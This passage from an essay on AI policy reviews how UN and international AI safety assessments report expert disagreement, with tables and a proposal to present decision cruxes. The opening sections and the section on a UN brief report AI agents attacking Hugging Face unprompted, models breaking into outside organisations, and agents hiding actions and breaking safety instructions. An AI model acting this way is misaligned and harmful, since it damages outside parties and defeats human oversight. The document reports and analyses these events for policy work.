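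Companies nevertheless paused some training on their own that summer. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and the company suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models until it had more safeguards.

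The companies seem to have paused because they no longer believed their existing controls could contain the agents they were already running. Experts had long disputed whether AI systems would escape human control, and the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project had expected real demonstrations to affect them more than arguments. The companies did not need to settle how likely extinction was, or wait for rivals to stop, before pausing. But these pauses are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year, because they were short or partial and cost much less than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December.

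On 12 September, Amodei then called for the whole industry to slow down. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

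The *AI 2027* group and Kapoor and Narayanan already disagreed about how far AI will speed up its own development, and this was one of their main disputes. The dispute continues outside the field. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, calls much of the alarm hyperbole. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, points out that the leading developers could profit from a slowdown, because most business customers do not use their newest models. A financial motive makes Amodei's change of mind weaker evidence of the danger, though it does not make his reasons false.

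In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation to limit the pace of development but still rejected a full pause. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed AI could be safe. His position therefore depends partly on whether AI can be safe, but he did not say what evidence would settle that question.

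His proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon, of the safety group CivAI, who thinks the proposed waits are too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, doubts that Anthropic will support strong legislation, because the only federal bill it had backed would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

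President Donald Trump refused to slow development. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. But his administration agreed to a voluntary safety accord with leading companies and a channel for reporting AI incidents to China. In February, Anthropic had observed that US policy was prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth. If those priorities explain the refusal, the relevant disputes are whether rivals would catch up during a slowdown and how much the delayed benefits are worth. A higher estimate of the risk might not change the decision unless it also changed how the government weighed those concerns.

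Voters may have done more than experts to change policymakers' options. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects new bills on the safety of advanced models but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. The new Congress meets in January 2027, two months before the start of the period in which Amodei fears a far more destructive swarm.

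## How international AI assessments report disagreement now

The United Nations panel on AI finds that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI. Few governments can survey the experts themselves, but they can turn to *assessments*, reports in which an expert body summarises the state of knowledge for governments. The two main assessments of AI are the UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report.

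### Who writes them

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and later appointed its 40 members, who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The panel describes its task as documenting the evidence, "consensus and disagreements", and urgent knowledge gaps. It must remain "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. It released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

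The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is older. Countries at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for it. The UK government commissioned it and AISI provides the secretariat, according to the report's Office of the Chair. The latest full edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and his co-authors write that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes, on a page with the same title, that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

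The two assessments are not independent. Besides Bengio, at least three members of the UN panel (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to the 2026 Safety Report. The panel also cites that report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. A government that finds the same claim in both should not count it as two independent confirmations.

### How disagreement enters the text

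The UN panel's report represents a "broad consensus" among its members, and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. This lets 40 people publish together without giving each of them a veto. But readers cannot tell which findings members rejected or how many members objected.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big US technology companies. Members also differ in emphasis in public. At an event in September, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. In the July press release, Bengio had stressed that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't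 cause catastrophic harm. Both statements could be true, and neither shows whether Barral and Bengio would favour different policies.

The Safety Report's contributors include Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who publicly took opposing positions on how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI varies "greatly", as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think the likelihood is modest but the risk deserves attention because the result would be so severe.

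That sentence accurately warns against assuming that experts agree, but it sorts them by their estimate of the risk. People who consider loss of control likely and people who see a modest chance of a very severe outcome may well be on the same side of the flip point for an inexpensive precaution, but a government could not learn this from the sentence.

### An audit of nine passages

The table covers eight passages from the UN report and, for comparison, the 2025 Safety Report's sentence on loss of control. The UN passages come from different chapters and describe conflicting studies, rival forecasts, disputes between unnamed experts and missing evidence. The selection is weighted towards subjects on which a government might act.

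This sample is not random, so it cannot show how often either assessment leaves something out, and it includes only one sentence from the Safety Report, which is far too little to judge that report. For the UN report, "not stated" means that neither the passage nor the surrounding discussion gives an answer, while for the Safety Report it means only that the quoted sentence doesn't give one.

| Passage | Who disagrees | Why | What would settle it | Which policy it bears on |
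|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment fell among young US workers in jobs exposed to AI, but Danish data show almost no effect | Two cited studies | Different institutions | Partly: better national statistics | Not stated |
| Economic forecasts range from tiny gains to a tenfold rise in output | Cited forecasts | Different assumptions, such as how quickly firms adopt AI | Partly: better national statistics | Not stated |
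| Most disagreement about economic effects lies within scenarios of AI progress | Experts in one survey | How labour markets absorb AI | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI that writes code may speed up AI development | "Some forecasters" | Only one side's reason | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI may have interfered in recent elections | "Some experts" and "others" | Partly: the role of an online platform | Not stated | Governance frameworks in general |
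| The extent of the risk from biological and chemical misuse is poorly understood | No dispute reported | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI's environmental effects are growing, but measurement is poor | No dispute reported | No standard reporting | Standard measurement over AI's whole life cycle | Not stated |
| There is little evidence on whether governance instruments work | No dispute reported | Few measure their real effects | The panel plans a brief on evaluation | Governance instruments in general |
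| Safety Report, 2025: loss of control is implausible, likely or in between | "Some", for each view | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the nine passages identifies a specific policy that would be better or worse depending on the answer. The UN panel explains better why findings differ, but some of its explanations go beyond the evidence it presents.

In its passage on jobs, for example, the panel reports that Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data show effects near zero. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the passage gives no age group for the Danish data. If the studies covered different kinds of workers, that could explain part of the contrast. A government thinking of copying Danish labour policy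 would first want a comparison of similar workers in both countries.

The panel is also inconsistent about elections. It says in an early chapter that there are documented cases of AI-generated deepfakes heavily influencing elections. In a later chapter, it says that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and others contest this. One of those cases is the presidential election that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled, where the role of an online platform is still disputed. An official who read only the early chapter would not know that experts disagree.

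The dispute over whether AI will speed up its own development gets even less space. It divided the *AI 2027* group from Kapoor and Narayanan, and Amodei gave the possibility of such a speed-up as one reason for wanting to slow the industry down. The panel mentions that some forecasters expect a feedback loop but does not explain why others doubt it, so readers cannot tell what evidence to watch for.

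### The list of evidence gaps

The UN report ends with a list of areas in which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

1. Economic growth and productivity
2. Jobs
3. Malicious use of chemical and biological technologies
4. The environment
5. The global AI supply chain
6. The effectiveness of governance instruments
7. Effects on individuals and societies

The panel presents these gaps as examples and does not explain their order. It does not say which are most urgent, although it considers identifying urgent gaps part of its task. It lists the effectiveness of governance instruments sixth, after the supply chain, even though that effectiveness is relevant to almost any policy a government might adopt.

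The list also leaves out some large uncertainties, such as the speed of AI progress. Elsewhere in the report, the panel describes keeping AI agents controllable as an unsolved problem and warns that safety tests are becoming less reliable. The list includes neither problem. It contains only examples, so these omissions do not mean that the panel considers the questions settled. But a research agency that used the list to divide its budget could easily overlook them.

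No single ranking of the gaps would suit every reader. A country that hosts leading developers may most need to know whether safety tests work, while one that imports all its AI may care more about jobs or about losing access to foreign models. The panel writes for all governments, and a general ranking would hide these differences between them. It could instead rank the gaps by their importance to a particular decision.

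### The footnote on economic disagreement

The UN report's most useful statement about disagreement is probably in a footnote to the economics chapter. According to the footnote, the "vast majority of expert disagreement is within scenarios, not between them", and the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI rather than whether AI advances.

The source, a survey by Karger and colleagues, supports the first of these claims. But the footnote leaves out that most of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Most of that uncertainty could remain even if the economists came to agree. The breakdown of growth forecasts also doesn't establish that labour markets are the reason for the disagreement. Economists could expect different growth because they disagree about investment, for example, or about how quickly companies will reorganise their work.

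If the footnote is broadly right, a finance ministry that waits for more capable models to show who is right about the economy may be waiting for the wrong evidence. It might learn more by tracking how companies use the models they already have, and whom they hire. The panel does not mention this. It recommends better national statistics on AI later in the same chapter, but does not connect them to this dispute.

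The main text and the footnote also describe the figure differently. In the main text, the panel gives about 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its workers and equipment. The footnote describes the 1.2% as total factor productivity growth, which would include improvements unrelated to AI. If the 1.2% is all due to AI, the surveyed economists expect AI to add more in one year than it adds over ten years in the chapter's most conservative forecast, which is less than 1%. If the 1.2% covers every source of growth, they may expect AI to add very little.

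### A brief about one incident

The panel can also publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. The first, released on 21 September 2026, covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and a limited search found no later one. This brief seems closer to what a government needs for a decision, because it starts from an event that calls for a response.

The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, gives two explanations for the attack. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

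The explanations point to different policies. If careless security was the whole problem, a government could focus on requiring developers to isolate test systems and protect passwords. If training was also to blame, those measures might fail once agents understood them well enough to plan around them, so the government would also have a reason to regulate training or fund research on it. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's warning that better planning can strengthen a misaligned system's unwanted behaviour.

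Both explanations can be true, and the panel appears to think they are. The press release does not say which experts consider better security sufficient, or what evidence would show they are wrong. It says the brief separates what the attack showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats uncertainty about one as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

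The brief also defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An expert could think this likely and still find it implausible that AI will permanently escape all human control. Some of the range of opinion in the 2025 Safety Report may therefore come from experts picturing different events. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for common terminology and comparable assessments to help countries cooperate on AI safety, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

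### Speed, governments and the ban on recommendations

The UN panel had only four months between its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, and the release of its report. Oweke notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years per assessment cycle, and the equivalent body for biodiversity about three. Those longer cycles allow for extensive review. The AI panel also had to write its own rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed ones, and its members meet mainly online. Its briefs come out faster than its annual reports and receive less scientific scrutiny. Some inconsistency between chapters is understandable under these conditions.

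The Safety Report faces a similar problem with speed, and supplements its full editions with shorter updates.

The bar on recommendations is a weaker explanation for why disagreements aren't linked to policy, at least in the UN report. The panel writes that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It also describes a UN-based platform as a promising place for governments, scientists and developers to talk. Stating neutrally which policies a dispute affects would be less like advice than these statements are.

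The panel's distance from governments may matter more. Governments help choose the questions that the IPCC examines, and they approve its summaries. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the AI panel works, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting arrangement protects the panel from political pressure, but it also means that no government formally tells the panel which policies are under consideration. The panel says it will take account of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in July 2026, and will accept new tasks from member states. Governments could use either route to ask about a particular decision.

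## Whether assessments should report decision cruxes first

The UN panel can still decide how its first comprehensive report, due in 2027, will present disagreement. Oweke notes that the panel has wide freedom over the form of its publications. The report could open with decision cruxes, or it could describe every serious view and let each government work out which disputes affect its decisions.

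### The case for putting decision cruxes first

Many officials will read only the summary of a long assessment. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) criticised how the IPCC's climate assessments handled uncertainty. According to passages quoted in Grist's *climate change the limits of consensus*, the IPCC's chapters explain the limits of its models, but these caveats are often cryptic or missing in the summaries. Policymakers and scientists then fix on the numbers in the summaries. A panel can therefore describe a dispute carefully in a late chapter and still leave most readers unaware of it.

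Listing every dispute in the summary would make them all look equally important, which could also mislead research agencies. The crane experts' second most likely explanation for the failed nests, for example, was hardly worth testing. An agency that funded AI research according to how much experts argue about each question could likewise pay for answers that would not change any decision.

A list of conflicting views also lets a government pick the expert who supports what it already wanted to do. Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, describes 63 studies that estimated the cost of the health and environmental damage from different energy technologies. Many gave narrow uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. By choosing among the studies, a government could justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

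Stirling, who has studied scientific advisory bodies and served on them, concluded that experts should stop presenting a single definitive answer. He wants "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions, values or interests behind each. The plural part favours a full catalogue, but the conditional part is close to reporting decision cruxes. For example, an official could be told that the invented testing rule is worth its cost if the chance of an accident is above 2%. This is conditional advice, and the official can use it more easily than a list of estimates.

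### Whether visible disagreement leads to inaction

People who oppose a policy can point to any disagreement among experts as a reason to wait, and the public may find this persuasive. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found in a survey experiment that even modest dissent reduced support. Stressing agreement does not necessarily increase support. In a later experiment in 27 countries, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change corrected many people's beliefs about what scientists think, but did not directly increase support for public action.

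Expert committees sometimes respond by keeping their disagreements private. The blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes the philosopher John Beatty on two possible motives. Experts may believe the public is better off if they speak with one voice, and they may want to protect their status. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, Beatty and Moore (2010) argue that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists. They think a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that the discussion is better when it includes a minority that the others cannot dismiss. They propose that scientists jointly accept a conclusion as the group's position while reporting accurately how far they agree. The UN panel already accepts conclusions jointly, but it doesn't report the objections.

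Reporting decision cruxes first may reduce public support less than listing every dispute, because the panel can begin with the policies that a dispute does not affect. For example, it could report that an adviser who puts the chance of the invented accident at 5% and one who puts it at 50% both have reason to support the testing rule. Researchers could test this by presenting the same disputes in both formats and asking people which policy they would choose.

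Policymakers may respond differently from the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that surveys about AI have covered political elites less than the public or AI experts. In 1999, Stirling and his colleagues mapped how leading scientific advisers ranked the options for genetically modified crops. Civil servants told him that the results would be "absolutely no use" to policymakers, but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed seeing the different perspectives laid out against a range of policies. This is one minister's reaction, reported by Stirling, a developer of the method.

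The Bank of England is a more established example. Its interest-rate committee reports members' contrasting recommendations and the reasons for them, and this has not stopped it from setting rates. However, the committee faces the same narrow question repeatedly, whereas the UN panel advises governments choosing among very different policies.

### The case for recording every view

The IPCC's treatment of sea level shows what an assessment can lose by leaving out a disputed possibility. In 2007 its summary projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The range left out the extra rise that would follow if the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets began to break up quickly, because the models could not represent that process. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The summary acknowledged that the ice sheets might contribute more, but the top of its range was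 lower than in the previous assessment. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the panel could have asked experts for estimates instead.

A letter in reply, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of these criticisms misleading, including the suggestion that a hurried search for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, sides with the critics and says that the sea later rose well above the projection. Whatever the reason for the omission, the published range was a poor basis for finding decision cruxes. Suppose a city was deciding whether a sea wall built for a one-metre rise would be high enough. The wall would be high enough for any rise from 18 to 59 cm, so disagreement within that range would not have changed the decision. The disagreement about the ice sheets might have changed it, but the range did not reflect that disagreement.

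Views that most experts reject can also turn out to be right. Assessments of the ozone layer in the 1970s and early 1980s relied on models of reactions between gases. Most researchers discounted certain other reactions, although some worried about them. In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which the discounted reactions were later found to explain.

These cases strongly support keeping a record of minority views, but they give weaker support for giving every view equal space in the summary. A view that would change the choice if it were right may belong on the first page, even if few experts hold it. In the earlier example, it was more valuable to investigate the 3% probability that the accident was far likelier than the advisers believed than to investigate the dispute between advisers whose estimates were 0.5% and 10%. An analyst who included only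 popular views would leave out that 3% possibility.

The options also change. A dispute about how China would respond to a compulsory slowdown matters little to a government that has ruled one out, but an election could make a slowdown an option again. If the panel had recorded only the disputes that mattered under the old government, it would have to start again, whereas with a full record it could repeat the test using the new options.

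An assessment can also lose legitimacy if it leaves views out. Oweke says the UN panel's political legitimacy depends partly on whether its reports represent diverse perspectives. Stirling, who was a member of a 2003 UK review of genetically modified crops, says that when the review openly discussed diverging views, supporters and critics worked together better, because neither side feared a report that declared it wrong. The review also met fierce resistance, and its minutes recorded covert attempts to damage Stirling's career.

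Dang proposes that scientific groups publish a minority report alongside the majority's when they cannot agree. The US National Institutes of Health allowed this for panels it convened from 1977 to 2013, and their more than 160 reports included only three minority reports. Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that the IPCC's rules also permit minority reports on its summaries, but members rarely use them. Allowing minority reports therefore seems unlikely to produce many of them, though the low numbers may partly reflect pressure to agree.

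Dang considers capture by special interests perhaps the most pressing objection to minority reports. A company could use one to cast doubt on a finding and delay regulation, as tobacco companies did with biased research. Dang would require dissenters to sign their reports, which would at least let readers check who employs them. A panel could also ask dissenters to state which policies their view would change. If it would change none, their report could go in the full record instead of the summary.

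### Whether naming cruxes amounts to recommending a policy

The UN panel must be policy-relevant without prescribing policy. It can say that one option is better above a certain level of risk and another is better below it without telling governments what to do, as long as it leaves open whether the actual risk is above or below that level. But this flip point can contain hidden value judgements. The 2% figure for the invented testing rule, for example, depends on how bad an accident would be. If the panel published only the 2%, it would be making that judgement for governments, so it should also show how the figure changes under different judgements.

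In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) argue that assessors cannot avoid values by sticking to facts, since even using a word like "risk" involves a judgement about what matters. They want assessors to act as mapmakers who set out several policy paths, with the goals, consequences and assumptions of each, and let policymakers choose among them.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch give the hypothetical example of a government that wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and energy companies begin to grow large amounts of fuel crops. These take up farmland, which could raise food prices, and clearing land for them could increase emissions. The government may then add food security to its goals or reconsider the 2°C target. Edenhofer and Kowarsch conclude that assessors should examine goals and policies together,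 because people may change their goals when they see what it would take to achieve them.

Something similar could happen with AI. A government that planned to restrict open-weight models to prevent misuse might discover that poorer countries depend heavily on them, and add access for those countries to its goals. A list of decision cruxes based only on the original goal would miss the disputes raised by the new one.

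The map and the list of cruxes complement each other. The map shows where each policy might lead, which an analyst must know to find the cruxes. The IPCC has already used parts of the approach. In 2011 it compared rival accounts of bioenergy's future, and in 2014 it examined the implications of more and less ambitious climate goals without recommending one.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit the work is immense. Researchers have published few evaluations of what existing climate policies achieved, and some governments do not want theirs evaluated. There are also few published evaluations of AI policies.

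Someone also has to choose which paths to map. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving policymakers and other stakeholders, and including paths that reflect opposing political positions. Assessors who choose decision cruxes have the same power. A full catalogue reduces that power but does not remove it, because its editors still decide which views are serious enough to include and how to describe them. The UN panel could invite governments to submit options and publish its reasons for leaving any out.

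### Whether experts would exaggerate

If a panel publishes a flip point, its experts will know how far they would have to shift an estimate to change the recommendation. Suppose five advisers honestly put the chance of the invented accident at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1.5% and 3%. The average is 1.4%, so a government that relies on the average should reject the testing rule. If the last adviser instead claims any figure above 6%, the average rises above the 2% flip point and the rule passes.

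Experts can exaggerate even if the flip point isn't published. Advisers already have a reason to give a p(doom) that favors the policy they want, such as a high one if they want stricter rules. How the panel reports the estimates may matter more than whether it publishes the flip point. If it reports how many advisers are on each side of 2%, the adviser at 3% gains nothing by claiming 10%, because both figures count as support for the rule.

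Advisers are then most tempted to misreport when their estimate is just on the wrong side of the threshold for the result they want. An adviser at 1.5% could claim 2.5%, and nobody could easily prove dishonesty. But mistakes near the threshold also do the least harm. If the true chance were 1.5%, adopting the rule would lose only 2.5 units on average. An adviser at 0.5% would have to quadruple their estimate, which is harder to defend to colleagues who ask for reasons.

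A panel could also reduce exaggeration a little by collecting estimates before it calculates the flip point, but experts would usually guess which answers favour which policy, especially if the panel asked how well each policy would work. Requiring experts to sign their estimates and give written reasons would make exaggeration riskier, but would also discourage experts whose honest views would annoy an employer.

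### A proposal for scientific consensus on AI policy

Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that no existing body builds consensus on policy among AI scientists, and that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should do so. He wrote the paper before the UN set up its AI panel. He praises the International AI Safety Report for summarising evidence and thinks it should keep to that job.

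Bommasani suggests starting with small trials: a year-round working group, a special track for papers on policy, and debates accompanied by surveys. He would begin with questions that depend heavily on technical expertise, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and how to set thresholds for regulation. He answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that they could still agree on how to measure something or how to reduce an uncertainty.

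The surveys could help identify decision cruxes if they asked what respondents believe about each policy option. Experts may not need to agree fully if all the credible estimates are on the same side of a flip point. Bommasani acknowledges that a focus on consensus can obscure extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from the AI industry. Bommasani believes the conference can manage this with rules like those it uses for conflicts of interest in peer review, but companies have more at stake when the result could be a regulation.

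He also warns that rival efforts to build consensus could fragment the field. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested nearly the opposite for climate science: short reports on particular risks, perhaps written by competing teams. Competing teams seem better suited to finding decision cruxes. If two teams with different assumptions identify the same crux, a government has more reason to trust the result than if one large group had negotiated it.

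### A short table backed by a full record

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) argue that people can keep different values, beliefs and preferences and still agree at another level, which they call "meta-consensus". Members of an assessment panel could similarly disagree about the answer to a question but agree on which policies the answer affects. The panel could show that agreement in a table at the front of the assessment, with a column for each of several kinds of government. The entries below illustrate the format.

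| Dispute | Country with leading AI developers | Country that regulates imported AI | Country with few technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers' tests find dangerous faults? | Whether to require independent tests | Whether to accept developers' results | Whose test results to rely on |
| How soon will open-weight models match the best closed ones? | Whether to restrict release | How soon to strengthen defences | When to ask for help with defences |
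| Would rivals join a slowdown? | Whether to slow its own developers | Whether to join an agreement | Whether to support an agreement at the UN |

Alongside the table, the panel would keep a searchable record of every serious view, including those that affect no current option. Each entry would give the date and the experts' names, reasons and estimates. A government considering a new policy could search the record for relevant disputes, and the panel could update the table when the options changed.

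Each row would also link to a fuller entry. The sample below covers the dispute over compute thresholds and uses the invented costs from that discussion. Testing a model costs 10 units and saves 50 on average if the model is dangerous. A report on a model costs 1 unit, and reports miss half of the dangerous models.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Dispute | What share of the models above a compute threshold are dangerous? |
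| Positions | Heim and Koessler: compute is a crude measure but a useful first filter. Hooker: it is too unreliable to write into law. Bommasani and others: it may work in combination with closer measures of risk. |
| Options affected | No threshold; reports on all models above it, with tests only for those the reports identify as dangerous; tests for all models above it |
| Flip points | No threshold is best below 5%, reports first from 5% to 30%, and tests for all above 30% |
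| What would move them | If reports caught every dangerous model, the flip points would be 2.5% and 90% |
| Evidence that would settle it | Independent tests of a random sample of models above the threshold, compared with their developers' reports |
| Related dispute | How many dangerous models are below the threshold, which affects whether to add another trigger |

The flip points come from comparing the options' average net benefits per model. If *q* is the share of models that are dangerous, testing every model is worth 50*q* − 10 units, and asking for reports first is worth 20*q* − 1. The two are equal when *q* is 30%.

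The row of positions has no estimates of *q* because Bommasani's summary of the debate gives none. To complete the entry, a panel would have to ask each side for an estimate. If the answers ranged from 10% to 20%, all sides would have a reason to support reports first at these costs, and their dispute about compute would not be a decision crux for this choice. If the answers ranged from 2% to 40%, the dispute would be a crux, and the panel could recommend the sample of independent tests as a research priority.
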